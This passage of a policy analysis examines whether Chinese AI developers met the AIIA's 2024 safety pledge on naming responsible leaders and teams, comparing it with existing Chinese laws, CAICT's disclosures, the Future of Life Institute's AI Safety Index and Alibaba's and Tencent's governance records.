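Refusals stop some misuse, so a content team that blocks questions about nerve agents does useful work. Refusals matter less for open-weight models, because users can retrain a downloaded copy to answer. TC260's second framework recognises this danger and proposes stronger assessment of how flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. Before releasing an open-weight model, the developer needs to know what the model could do without its refusals.

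Security teams are a partial exception. If a company keeps its model private, engineers who prevent its theft also keep it from people who would misuse it. That benefit disappears once the company publishes the weights.

A team that handles only content, data security or reliability can satisfy Commitment I if it assesses AI risks and has a responsible leader. If a company describes its team only as responsible for "AI *anquan*", that is evidence of a safety team but not of any work on severe risks.

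## Safety officers and committees that Chinese rules already required

By December 2024, Chinese law already required every signatory to have a person responsible for network security. Many also needed officers for data security and personal information, and since December 2023 some AI developers had needed an ethics committee. No law required a leader for AI safety as such, but a signatory usually had someone on staff whose job could be extended to cover it.

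### Officers for networks, data and personal information

The Cybersecurity Law has been in force since June 2017, according to NPC Observer's page *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The law requires every "network operator", meaning anyone who owns or runs a network or provides a service over one, to designate a person responsible for cybersecurity. Operators of critical information infrastructure (systems whose failure could severely endanger national security or the public interest) must also set up a specialised security body and run background checks on the people in charge.

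The law stayed unchanged until an amendment took effect on 1 January 2026, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) notes. The amendment raised fines and added an article on AI. The new Article 20, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, but it creates no post and gives companies no duties. The duty to designate a responsible person remains, renumbered from Article 21 to Article 23.

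The penalties are modest for a large company. If an operator has no responsible person, the authorities can order it to appoint one and may fine it 10,000 to 50,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $7,400). Fines can reach 10 million yuan only if the failure has exceptionally severe consequences. In those cases the authorities also fine the managers directly responsible up to 1 million yuan each. Commitment I does not make managers personally liable.

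The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, adds a duty for companies that process "important data", a legal category for data whose leak or misuse could harm national security or the public interest. Article 27 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires these companies to "be clear about" who is responsible for data security and to have a management body for it. The Chinese verb for "be clear about" is 明确, which Commitment I also uses. The Cybersecurity Law uses 确定 ("determine") in the Chinese text reproduced in Eduverse's *网络安全法(2025修正)*. The pledge's phrase for its leader is the Data Security Law's phrase without the word for "data".

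Under Article 52 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a company must appoint an officer for personal information protection if the number of people whose data it handles reaches a threshold set by the cyberspace regulator. The regulator's 2025 rules on compliance audits use one million people. The company must publish a way to contact the officer and give the officer's name to the authorities. Commitment I includes neither requirement. The largest platforms must also have an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise how they handle personal data.

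The network security officer is responsible for the servers that run AI models, the data security officer for important data in the training set, and the personal information officer for users' chat logs. The law does not require any of the three to find out what a model can do.

### Rules on algorithms and chatbots

The cyberspace regulator's rules on AI services relate more directly to AI models but contain much less about safety positions within companies. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) summarises two of them. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover news feeds, short video, search ranking and online shopping. The rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover generated text, voices, images and virtual people. Both require companies to file their algorithms with the regulator if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise the public.

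Article 7 of the recommendation rules requires a company to employ professional staff in keeping with the size of its service, and to have systems for reviewing its algorithms and their ethics. It does not mention an officer, but the filing form appears to ask for a person responsible for algorithm security. If so, that person was probably the closest thing most signatories had to an AI safety leader before the pledge, at least on paper.

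The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, do not create such a post. They require providers to train the workers who label their training data, and to complete a security assessment and a filing if the service could influence public opinion.

In February 2024, TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published a more detailed technical document, a forerunner of the 2025 national standard for generative AI. It calls for chatbot providers to put someone in charge of intellectual property in training data and outputs, and to employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. The document is formally guidance, but few companies would ignore it because they use it to prepare the assessment they need before launch.

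### The ethics committee

Of the bodies that Chinese rules already required, ethics committees come closest to judging AI models themselves. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies required organisations to set them up in trial measures that took effect on 1 December 2023. Under Article 4, an organisation must have a committee if it works in life sciences, medicine or AI and its research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics (CSET's English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, 2025). Other organisations may set one up if they need it.

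The measures do not define a sensitive area. The best guide is their appendix, which lists seven kinds of research that need a second review by outside experts. Three of them can involve AI:

- systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithmic models and applications that can mobilise public opinion
- highly autonomous decision-making systems where safety or health is at risk

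A company could hardly argue that research on this list is not sensitive. A popular chatbot plausibly falls under the second item, so most signatories that build language models probably needed a committee a year before they signed.

The committee must have at least seven members, including technical experts, people with a background in ethics or law, and members from outside the organisation. The company has to fund it and let it work independently. Two-thirds of the members present must approve a project. The committee reviews the project again, generally within 12 months, and can suspend or end it.

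Commitment I gives nobody this kind of power, so on this point it is weaker than a rule that was already in force. The committee's power covers only research and development projects, though, and a company could argue that releasing a finished model is a separate decision.

A company without a committee can commission another organisation's committee to do the review. The penalty clause lists research carried out without review, but not the lack of a committee.

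Companies must register each new committee, including its members and charter, on a national platform within 30 days and report on its work every year. The government should therefore have a dated record of each committee, evidence that outsiders usually lack. The duty was probably new to many companies. When the measures came out in October 2023, Han Kun headed its client note with a warning that businesses might need ethics committees.

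### What became of the August 2025 draft

In August 2025 MIIT and ten other bodies published draft measures on ethics management for AI. The final version is titled *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026), roughly "Trial Measures for AI Ethics Review and Services". It is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect on issue, though Han Kun says it was published and took effect on 2 April.

The measures set out duties and provide for penalties under existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, understates their force by calling them a "guideline".

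The main change is that the final Article 9 requires organisations that do AI research and development to set up an AI ethics committee in line with Article 4 of the 2023 measures, without the draft's condition that they have "the necessary prerequisites". Under the draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a start-up could have argued that it lacked those prerequisites.

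Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a newsletter article with an unofficial translation, interprets the rules to mean that all companies engaged in AI development need a committee. A narrower reading fits the text better. Article 4 makes a committee compulsory only where research is sensitive, and the final measures refer back to it. Under Article 12, applicants whose organisation has no committee are to go to an outside "service centre" for the review. That clause would be less necessary if every company had to have a committee, although it might be meant for companies that have not yet complied.

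On the narrower reading, the 2026 measures barely change which companies need a committee, but committees must now include experts in AI technology, applications, ethics and law. The measures also confirm that a small developer can meet its review duty without its own committee, so a company such as 01.AI could lawfully have none, provided that someone competent reviews its sensitive work.

The draft required a project leader to assess ethical risks from a technology's intended use, misuse and abuse, but the final version mentions only risks from its expected application. The 2025 Framework, by contrast, had just added a promise on abuse. The committee must still check whether users can control and intervene in a system and whether the system holds up in extreme conditions, but neither check is a test for dangerous capabilities.

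The expert review will also affect fewer chatbots than the list covers. The new measures list the same three AI categories, according to China Electronics News, an industry newspaper. But Article 26 waives the expert review if a service already goes through filing or approval and the regulator checks its ethics as part of that process. The company's own committee, or a service centre, still has to review the project.

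In May 2026, MIIT launched a pilot programme in regions with national AI pilot zones to explore practical ways of carrying out AI ethics reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

### The posts side by side

| Source and start date | Post or body | Status | Are AI models covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, June 2017 | Person responsible for cybersecurity | Binding | Only as part of the network |
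| Cybersecurity Law, for critical infrastructure | Specialised security body with a vetted head | Binding | Only as part of the infrastructure |
| Data Security Law, September 2021 | Person responsible for data security and a management body, if the company processes important data | Binding | Training and user data only |
| Personal Information Protection Law, November 2021 | Personal information protection officer, above a threshold | Binding | Personal data only |
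| Recommendation algorithm rules, March 2022 | Professional staff to match the service | Binding | Yes, for the services covered |
| Generative AI measures, August 2023 | No post; training for data labellers | Binding | Yes |
| Ethics review measures, December 2023 | Ethics committee, if AI research is sensitive | Binding, on trial | Yes |
| TC260 technical document, February 2024 | Person in charge of intellectual property; monitoring staff | Guidance | Yes, for public chatbots |
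| Commitment I, December 2024 | Safety team or structure, specialists, responsible leader | Voluntary | Yes |
| AI ethics measures, March 2026 | AI ethics committee, or review by a service centre | Binding, on trial | Yes |

### What Tencent had to have before it signed

Tencent is a useful example because it runs social media, games, a cloud business and its own language models. Singer cites a November 2024 judgement that its Hunyuan model was world class by some measures, so Tencent was already developing models before the pledge.

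From 2017, the law required Tencent to have a person responsible for cybersecurity. Tencent also needed a personal information protection officer, because its messaging service WeChat has more than a billion users, which is above any plausible threshold. From March 2022, its use of feeds and recommendations meant it had to employ algorithm staff.

The remaining requirements are less certain to have applied to Tencent. It needed a data security officer and a management body if it processed important data, which is very likely for a company of its size, though outsiders cannot check. It also needed the specialised security body if the authorities had classed any of its systems as critical infrastructure, but they do not publish a list. An ethics committee was very probably compulsory from December 2023, because Tencent was developing models for public use that could influence opinion. Tencent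 could in theory have commissioned another organisation's committee, but with its resources it would have had little reason to.

Before December 2024, Chinese rules already required Tencent to have at least two named officers and a body of algorithm specialists, and very probably a third officer and a committee. With small changes to their duties, these people could have met all of Commitment I's staffing requirements. The rules did not require Tencent to set risk baselines for its models in the pledge's sense, so that part of Commitment I went beyond the law. These legal requirements don't prove that Tencent filled the posts.

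### Extending an old post

The overlap makes it hard to say what the pledge caused. Suppose a signatory has had a data security officer since 2021 and announces in February 2025 that she now also oversees the safety of its models. Because her responsibility for AI is new, the company's leader counts as "new" under the four findings. But the change may have taken only one line in an internal memo, and it matters little unless she now has staff who test models.

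If another signatory set up an AI ethics committee in September 2025, the committee would also count as "new", but the pledge would be only one of three possible reasons for it. The company might instead have been catching up with the 2023 measures or preparing for the draft that MIIT published in August 2025. Outsiders could not separate these motives without internal documents, and the company itself might find it difficult.

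A new ethics committee is therefore weak evidence that the pledge changed anything. A named head of AI safety is somewhat better evidence because no statute requires one, although some companies may have appointed one because of the filing rules. The best evidence would be a team doing work that none of these rules require, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

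Older bodies also need careful interpretation. A company that set up an ethics committee in 2022 acted before it had to, but a committee that first appears in early 2024 was more likely set up because of the measures that had just come into force.

### Whether a voluntary post becomes compulsory

Singer traces the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes back to the alliance's pledge and recommendations of 2019 and 2020. Even if Commitment I added little at first, the role of safety leader, voluntary in 2024, could likewise become compulsory.

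The order of events fits his claim. The AIIA published its draft pledge in May 2019, the recommendation rules took effect in March 2022, and the deep synthesis rules followed in January 2023. MIIT co-signed both sets of rules with the cyberspace regulator, so the alliance's work had at least an official channel into the regulations.

But the order of events alone is weak evidence that pledges lead to regulation. Regulators had their own reasons to act on algorithms and deepfakes, and might have made rules on both without any pledge. Singer also picks cases where regulation followed. A fair test would include the AIIA recommendations that regulators did not take up, which he does not discuss.

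Most of the requirements for officers and committees predate Commitment I. Chinese rules made the cybersecurity officer compulsory in 2017, the data security officer in 2021 and the ethics committee in 2023.

The committee that the AI ethics measures require goes back to the 2023 measures, which the final text cites. The AI ethics measures are therefore weaker support for Singer's theory than they first appear to be, although MIIT published the draft eight months after the pledge and the final text followed in 2026. Neither they nor the amended Cybersecurity Law, which legislators passed ten months after the pledge with a new article on AI, mentions a responsible leader for AI safety.

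It is too early to count this silence against his theory. If the gaps of 34 and 44 months repeat, a compulsory version of Commitment I would arrive between October 2027 and August 2028, but two earlier cases are a weak basis for a forecast. CAICT's planned industry standard on AI risk management may come sooner than a law. Such standards are usually voluntary, but they gain force when a regulator or a large customer asks for compliance.

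## What the companies disclosed in July 2025 and how it was checked

In July 2025, eighteen companies described on a public website how they carry out the Commitments. CAICT and the AIIA launched the site around the time of the World AI Conference, after CAICT spent several months collecting the material. The site is the closest thing to an official record of compliance, but it has little information about what any particular company has done.

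### The 43 practices

CAICT counts 43 "typical practices" (典型实践) on the site, arranged under the six commitments. They include the organisational structure of safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. The first three fall under Commitment I. CAICT does not say how many entries concern safety teams, and it does not name any team or responsible leader in its account of the exercise.

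Soon after the site launched, Concordia AI found brief, "relatively generic" summaries that gave no detailed picture of individual companies. It calls the 43 items "common practices", so one entry may combine the answers of several companies. CAICT's phrase could also mean examples picked from particular companies.

The disclosures appear thin. The site has 43 entries, but it would have at least 108 if all eighteen companies had reported separately on all six commitments. If each entry covers one company and one commitment, the average company described two or three practices and skipped more than half of the pledge. If the entries combine several companies' answers, the companies may have covered more of the pledge, but readers cannot tell which company does what.

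If an entry read, in effect, "the company has a dedicated AI safety team under a senior manager", it would support only a finding of "claimed", even with a company's name beside it, because it would not give the team's name, founding date or remit.

CAICT may hold better evidence than it published, because it had asked signatories in advance for the structure of their safety teams and the site has only summaries. Its report also describes practices at named signatories, such as China Mobile's internal guidelines on AI risk, but does not state whether these examples came from the disclosures.

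### Which signatories took part

CAICT does not name the eighteen companies. By Concordia AI's count, 22 companies had signed when the site appeared, including the original seventeen. If only signatories took part, four of them disclosed nothing.

At most five of the eighteen companies were newcomers, so at least thirteen of the original seventeen signatories took part. At least one newcomer did too, since there were only seventeen original signatories. The four companies that stayed out could be original signatories, newcomers or a mixture.

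It would be useful to know which signatories have no entry. A newcomer that signed shortly before the site opened may not have had time to prepare one. An original signatory had seven months, so its absence would be the first visible sign that it had lost interest in the pledge. CAICT may prefer not to publish a list of the missing signatories, because it relies on companies' goodwill to keep the exercise going.

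There is no clear public sign of a second round of disclosures in 2026. CAICT's January 2026 report does not announce one, and the 2026 exercise that ChinAI describes is a set of safety tests that companies register for. The AIIA has also led 13 Chinese companies in signing separate commitments on AI agent safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The alliance has since been collecting good practices and running security tests in response to OpenClaw, an AI agent, with a focus on cloud providers.

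A single round of disclosures shows at best that a safety team existed by July 2025. A second round would help show when companies set up these structures. If a company described no safety team in July 2025 but a named one a year later, an outsider could reasonably infer that it had set the team up in between.

### Whether DeepSeek was absent

CAICT's notice on the 2025 Framework lists no company as a signatory, so DeepSeek was absent from the second round of commitments only in the sense that every other company was, including Alibaba and Tencent. Elmgren and colleagues described DeepSeek as absent, which misleadingly implied that it had backed away from its promise.

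DeepSeek was still a signatory to the original pledge. Concordia AI reported that the July 2025 website showed five new signatories "joining the original group of 17 companies", which included DeepSeek.

The claim could still be true of the disclosures, since four signatories did not take part, but the limited evidence suggests otherwise. At most four of the original seventeen signatories stayed out, so any given one of the seventeen probably took part. The reader who called the article misleading also claimed that DeepSeek was among the companies that disclosed, but this is weak support because the comment links to CAICT's site without quoting anything from it.

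Elmgren and colleagues probably mistook the Framework for a new pledge with its own signatories. Their broader point, that the real test is whether developers comply, does not depend on that error. DeepSeek probably participated, but this does not show that it has a safety team, since a company could take part by describing only its data security.

### Self-reporting and the tests still to come

The companies supplied the information about themselves, and CAICT treats independent confirmation as a future task. In its January 2026 report, CAICT suggests that the industry could use the pledge, trials in controlled environments and partnerships with third parties to carry out practical tests, partly to ensure that the disclosures are true and the measures work.

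CAICT had already named testing as a next step when it launched the Framework in July 2025, and testing was still a next step six months later. The same notice reported that foreign participants at the conference had highly praised the companies' voluntary efforts, which nobody had yet verified.

CAICT reasonably attributes part of the delay to inconsistent testing. Chinese and foreign organisations have built many evaluation systems but do not agree on what to test or how, so their results are hard to compare. CAICT points to a possible model in a pilot run by Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested and audited under a common framework. The organisers published a report on the common problems.

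A tester can attack a model to check a company's claims under Commitment II, or look for vulnerabilities in the company's servers to check its claims under Commitment IV. Neither test would show whether the company has made anyone responsible for AI safety, which falls under Commitment I. To check that, an auditor would need documents such as an organisation chart, a letter of appointment and the minutes of risk meetings, and would ideally interview staff.

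CAICT's planned industry standard on AI risk management could provide a basis for that kind of audit, but CAICT has not announced that it will use the standard to check the July 2025 disclosures.

### A small department in a large group

The same CAICT report warns companies in unusually direct terms that 小部门难以撬动大集团, roughly "a small department can hardly move a large group", because AI safety is usually handled by one business department but depends on staff in several others. As AI spreads through the company, the rules for managing it have to spread too, and a single department struggles to coordinate the rest.

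In a hypothetical group with a cloud division and a shopping app, the AI safety team sits inside the cloud division and can test the models that division sells. The shopping app then builds a customer assistant on one of those models, and the team wants to see the chat logs and delay the launch by two weeks. The app's managers answer to a different executive and have a sales target to meet, so the team cannot require either step unless someone senior to both divisions supports it.

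CAICT cites no survey or company for its observation, so the word "usually" rests on its own authority. The observation is still worth taking seriously. CAICT was in a good position to know, because it had asked signatories to describe their safety teams the previous year. It also has an interest in presenting the pledge as a success, and this observation does not help it do that.

The warning concerns companies with several roles, such as developing a model, running it and using it in their own products. Alibaba and Tencent are clear examples. The problem is probably milder at a start-up that mostly builds models, because it has fewer departments to coordinate, but its safety staff may still have little say over a launch date.

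CAICT's remedies are mostly organisational. It advises senior management to approve and issue the company's AI rules, and each company to put its experts on algorithms, data and ethics in one specialised team. It also recommends regular internal audits. One of its examples is IBM's Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology, which combines staff from privacy, law, IT and security. CAICT does not recommend giving the safety leader the power to stop a release, so the business side might still be able to overrule the safety team even at a company that followed all the advice.

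The team's place in the company therefore matters about as much as its existence to anyone reading the disclosures. A committee that reports to the group's chief executive has a realistic chance of influencing several divisions, while a team within one product unit is much less likely to do so, however capable its staff are.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known outside assessment that covers any of the signatories. The institute aims to publish it twice a year, and the July 2026 edition is the fourth. It grades nine developers, three of them Chinese: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (the current name of Zhipu). It does not cover the other fourteen original signatories.

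The institute's staff first gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. For this edition, they used information available up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not.

Seven outside experts then grade the companies, each in the domains that match their expertise. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing and is one of the leaders of CnAISDA. The experts grade against an absolute standard and decide how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averages their grades within each domain and then averages the domain grades.

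The institute also gives the experts a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain, so that they don't judge Chinese companies by American and European habits, such as publishing long policy documents voluntarily.

| Domain | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | Anthropic (ranked first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | D- | C- | C- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D- | D- | B- |
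| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | F | D- | B |
| Information sharing | D- | D | D | B+ |
| **Overall** | F | D- | D- | C+ |

Since the winter 2025 edition, DeepSeek has fallen from D to F and Z.ai from D to D-, while Alibaba Cloud has stayed at D-. Companies outside China also received low grades, with the American company xAI and the French company Mistral failing overall. Six of the nine companies received an F for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

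### What the Index found on risk governance

The safety frameworks domain is the closest to Commitment I. One of its four indicators, risk governance, covers whether a company has clear owners for its risks and independent oversight of them.

None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework. The experts gave them a little credit for signing safety commitments. For Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, this presumably means the AIIA's pledge, since neither signed at Seoul. One expert dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but not DeepSeek, received slightly more credit because they have dedicated safety teams.

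A sheet that the Future of Life Institute prepared for the winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index compares who makes release decisions at each company, who advises on them, who audits the process and who oversees it. Under each heading, the institute reported finding no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

The sheet lists three teams at Z.ai (evaluation, safety and post-training) with 20 to 30 technical employees in total. Z.ai preferred not to disclose the teams' mission and scope. Z.ai has a written policy of notifying the regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold.

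This is much more specific than CAICT's summary of the July 2025 disclosures but shares some of its weaknesses. It appears to be Z.ai's own account, and it gives no founding dates, so it doesn't show whether the teams existed before the pledge. The headcount may also overstate the company's safety staff. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training, and much of that work usually has nothing to do with safety.

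Anthropic's entry on the same sheet is fuller. The company has a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose written duties include designing and enforcing its safety policy. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a model goes ahead, then send their decisions to the board. The post closely matches the responsible leader in Commitment I, but it also carries authority over releases, which the Chinese text does not mention.

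The Index also weakens the judgement that Zhipu has partly met its Seoul promises. That judgement relied on the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), which seemed to show that Zhipu had published a framework and was still implementing it. The governance sheet and the July 2026 edition both contradict this. Zhipu had therefore probably not published a framework, the central Seoul requirement, by mid-2026.

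In the July 2026 edition, the institute recommends that all three Chinese companies publish a full safety framework and governance structure, set up and publicise a whistleblowing policy, and do their own safety research. It criticises them for deferring entirely to government guidance on highly advanced AI, an approach it calls "complete passivity".

### What a low grade means

A low grade is good evidence that a company publishes little, but weaker evidence of poor safety practice. The institute acknowledges that it can hardly tell the two apart, because companies control what they disclose. It also cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

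The experts disagreed about how to treat a lack of information. On governance and accountability, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek and Z.ai, while others noted that there were no reported cases of either company punishing a whistleblower. Neither observation shows how the companies are run.

The Index also measures something other than what the pledge requires. A company could have a specialist team, a responsible leader, baselines and a full risk management process, keep all of it private, and receive an F for its safety framework while still complying with Commitment I. The grades therefore cannot show whether a signatory has kept its promise, although the evidence behind them can help.

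The institute also campaigns on large-scale AI risks, and its Index gives a whole domain to existential safety, which the Commitments barely cover. A Chinese company might reasonably object that it loses marks for ignoring a standard it never accepted. That objection is weaker for risk governance, because the Commitments include having a responsible leader and disclosing governance measures.

### Concordia AI's reports and model tests

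Concordia AI also follows these companies. It published the 2026 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report on 14 July 2026, with an interactive companion website. The previous edition surveyed safety and governance developments across the country between May 2024 and June 2025.

It also tests models directly on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stopped improving. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

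These tests have an advantage over the disclosures and the Index because they do not depend on companies' descriptions of themselves. But they measure models rather than organisations. If a signatory's model readily helps with a cyberattack, the company may have no safety team, or it may have a good one that the product managers ignored. CAICT's warning about small departments makes the second possibility plausible.

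### How researchers scored the White House commitments

American companies have faced a more systematic check on their voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. The scores were based on the companies' publicly disclosed behaviour, judged against detailed criteria for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the scores varied widely.

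The AIIA's pledge does not seem to have had a comparable study, but the method would transfer easily. A simple rubric for Commitment I might give one point for each of five things that a company has made public:

- a named safety team or structure
- a remit that covers the risks of AI models
- a responsible leader, by name or by post
- a risk baseline
- a process for managing risk from development through deployment

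A company that named its safety team and published nothing else would score one out of five, or 20%. A company that described an AI safety committee chaired by a vice-president and stated its remit, but gave no baseline or process, would score three out of five, or 60%. The same criteria apply to every company, so readers can see where the second did better.

The July 2025 disclosures would be hard to score this way because generic summaries would earn few points, and an entry that combines several companies' answers could not earn points for any single company.

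A rubric based on public behaviour gives zero to a company without a safety team and also to one that has a team but doesn't disclose it. That is defensible for a promise to publish something, but Commitment I is mainly a promise to set something up. Recording "none found" as a separate result avoids this problem but makes the ranking less tidy.

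## Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Ant and ByteDance after the pledge

Alibaba had an AI ethics committee before it signed the pledge and added AI safety rules and inspections afterwards. CAICT credits Tencent with an AI safety governance body but gives no name or date, so the finding for Tencent is "claimed". The findings for Baidu, Ant and ByteDance remain open. The evidence on them comes from CAICT's January 2026 report, which names no safety body at any of the three. A finding of "none found" would also require a search of the companies' own annual and environmental, social and governance (ESG) reports, where such bodies usually appear.

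The July 2025 disclosures are of little use for comparing the five, because CAICT does not attribute entries to companies. If only signatories took part, at most four of the original seventeen did not, so at least one of these five must have disclosed something.

### Alibaba's committee before the pledge

Alibaba's main body for AI is its Committee on Governance of Ethics in Science and Technology. *Alibaba's CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*, an article on the company's news site, Alizila, covers the launch. The committee's task was to design an ethical framework for AI, with rules and accountability mechanisms for areas such as algorithmic governance and privacy. Seven outside experts in technology, law and philosophy joined staff from the legal and compliance teams and from DAMO Academy, Alibaba's research division.

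The committee was probably launched in September 2022, more than two years before the pledge. Whatever the exact month, Alibaba's ESG report for the year to March 2025 also suggests that the committee predates the pledge. By March 2025, Alibaba had two sets of group-wide ethics rules, at least five of its businesses had arrangements for ethics reviews, and the committee had launched a training course. A committee founded after the pledge would have had about three months to do all this.

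CAICT's statement that Alibaba has set up an AI safety governance organisation probably refers to this committee. If so, the organisation is older than the pledge.

The group committee writes policy, designs the review process and supplies technical tools, while each business writes its own detailed rules and reviews its own projects. If DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, wanted to add an AI assistant that summarises meetings, DingTalk's reviewers would presumably assess it. They would use a group checklist that includes legal compliance, informed consent, transparency and fairness.

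The five businesses Alibaba named in 2025 were its main Chinese shopping platforms, its international commerce group, DingTalk, the Quark app and its cloud division. The cloud division matters most for the pledge because it sells access to AI models.

Alibaba also had the officers that Chinese law requires, including a cybersecurity head for each business, whose described duties do not mention AI models.

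### Who answers for AI safety at Alibaba

Alibaba's chief technology officer chairs its ethics committee and heads a Technology Ethics Working Group. The working group reports to the Sustainability Steering Committee, which is made up of managers and reports to a committee of the board.

Alibaba identifies the committee's chair as its CTO but does not name the person. *Alibaba Appoints Its Youngest-Ever CTO in Major Executive Shake-up* (Dou, 2022) reports that Wu Zeming became CTO in December 2022, so he chaired the committee in early 2025 only if he was still CTO.

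A chair of this rank partly addresses CAICT's worry that a small safety department cannot influence a large group. But a CTO is normally responsible for building the technology the committee reviews, and so has reasons to want projects to go ahead. Commitment I allows this, because it does not require the responsible leader to be independent.

HKU's *Fu Hongyu* (2025), a biography on a University of Hong Kong website, describes Fu as the committee's head researcher. He also directs the AI Governance Center at AliResearch, Alibaba's research institute, where he studies AI governance and data regulation. The biography does not describe him as responsible for the safety of Alibaba's models, so he does not fit the pledge's idea of a responsible leader.

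Alibaba's CTO fits it reasonably well, but the ESG report shows only that the CTO was chairing the committee by 2025 and gives no starting date. The finding for Alibaba's leader is therefore "claimed", although the CTO may well have chaired the committee from its launch.

### What Alibaba changed afterwards

Alibaba's next ESG report, *2026 阿里巴巴環境、社會和治理報告* (2026), covers April 2025 to March 2026, entirely after the pledge. It differs from the previous report on several points.

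| | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics bodies within businesses | At least five businesses | All businesses |
| Group-wide rules | Ethics code and ethics review standards | The same two, plus rules on AI technology safety |
| Open-source model weights | Not mentioned in the ethics chapter | Subject to ethics review |
| AI safety inspections | None reported | Completed for the main businesses |
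| Chair of the committee | The CTO | Not stated in the ethics chapter |
| The AIIA pledge | Mentioned in the ethics chapter | Not mentioned in the ethics chapter |

The growth from five businesses to all of them may be smaller than it looks. The 2025 list gave only examples, so other businesses may already have had such a body. Alibaba also reorganised its businesses between the two reports, so "all" in 2026 covers a different set of units.

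Alibaba's review of open-source releases matters most for what reaches the public, because a downloaded model can run without many of the company's other safeguards, which are separate filters that check what users type and what the model answers. Alibaba says it has released more than 400 Qwen models as open source. It reviews the weights, datasets and code because, it explains, open-source projects spread widely and are hard to trace after release.

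It is less clear whether Alibaba's rules on AI technology safety (人工智能技術安全管理規範) concern safety or security, because *anquan* could mean either here. Alibaba lists them in its ethics chapter. In its cybersecurity chapter, it also reports new rules on AI safety, apparently the same document, and describes inspections based on them. The inspectors assessed AI risks in offices and live systems and checked whether each business had carried out the required controls, which sounds more like security work than testing what a model can do.

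The two chapters also describe different reporting lines. Technology ethics reports to the managers on the Sustainability Steering Committee. Cybersecurity reports directly to the board's Compliance and Risk Committee, which has an independent chair and is three-quarters independent directors. This committee also advises on pay, so that what the chief executives of subsidiary businesses earn reflects their record on compliance and risk. Alibaba does not make clear who enforces the AI safety rules. If enforcement runs through the cybersecurity line, the enforcers have influence over business heads, through pay, that the ethics committee doesn't clearly have. In that case, the move could matter more than the spread of ethics bodies.

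### Which kind of safety Alibaba's staff work on

Most of the work Alibaba describes concerns content, data and cybersecurity. Its main evaluation tool is S-Eval, which it built with Zhejiang University. S-Eval automatically generates test prompts for basic risks, adds prompts that attack the model's defences, and assesses the results. By 2026 it covered eight risk dimensions and 102 detailed risk types.

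In the year to March 2025, Alibaba also phased in attack testing for large models. It built a platform where testers look for weaknesses in a simulated environment, and invited outsiders to take part through a programme with Zhejiang, Tsinghua and Fudan universities. The following year it held a global AI security challenge in which more than 3,000 people ran tens of thousands of attack and defence tests.

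Alibaba does other work to comply with Chinese rules. Qwen was in the first batch of models certified under the 2025 national standard for generative AI, which Alibaba helped draft.

This is a substantial programme, but it does not clearly meet the three conditions for work on severe risks:

- **A named severe harm.** Alibaba's reports do not list the 102 risk types. Some may concern weapons, but an outsider reading the reports cannot tell.
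- **Capability without safeguards.** S-Eval appears to measure how safely a model answers, not what it could do without its refusals.
- **Influence on release.** The ethics review now covers open-source weights, but Alibaba does not state that a bad result would stop a release.

Alibaba does not report that its AI ethics reviewers can block a release, though it describes similar powers for other reviewers. A new app feature cannot launch until it passes a privacy review, and security experts at Alibaba Cloud can veto a product's design. The 2023 ethics measures let a committee reject or suspend research projects that it reviews, so Alibaba's committee may have more authority than the ESG reports suggest.

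CAICT implicitly draws the same distinction. It cites Alibaba as an example of a company that sets safety goals, with compliance points for personal information, content safety, model safety and intellectual property. For frontier risks, it cites OpenAI, whose framework covers cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous AI. The Future of Life Institute also found no public safety framework for Alibaba Cloud.

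Alibaba still scores four out of five (80%) on the rubric for Commitment I. It has published a named structure, a remit that covers AI, a leader identified by post, and a process that runs from selecting training data to monitoring after launch. It loses a point because it has not published a clear risk baseline, and its list of compliance areas does not set a minimum standard. The score reflects how much Alibaba discloses about its organisation, and a company could earn it without testing for any severe risk.

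### An old committee with a newer remit

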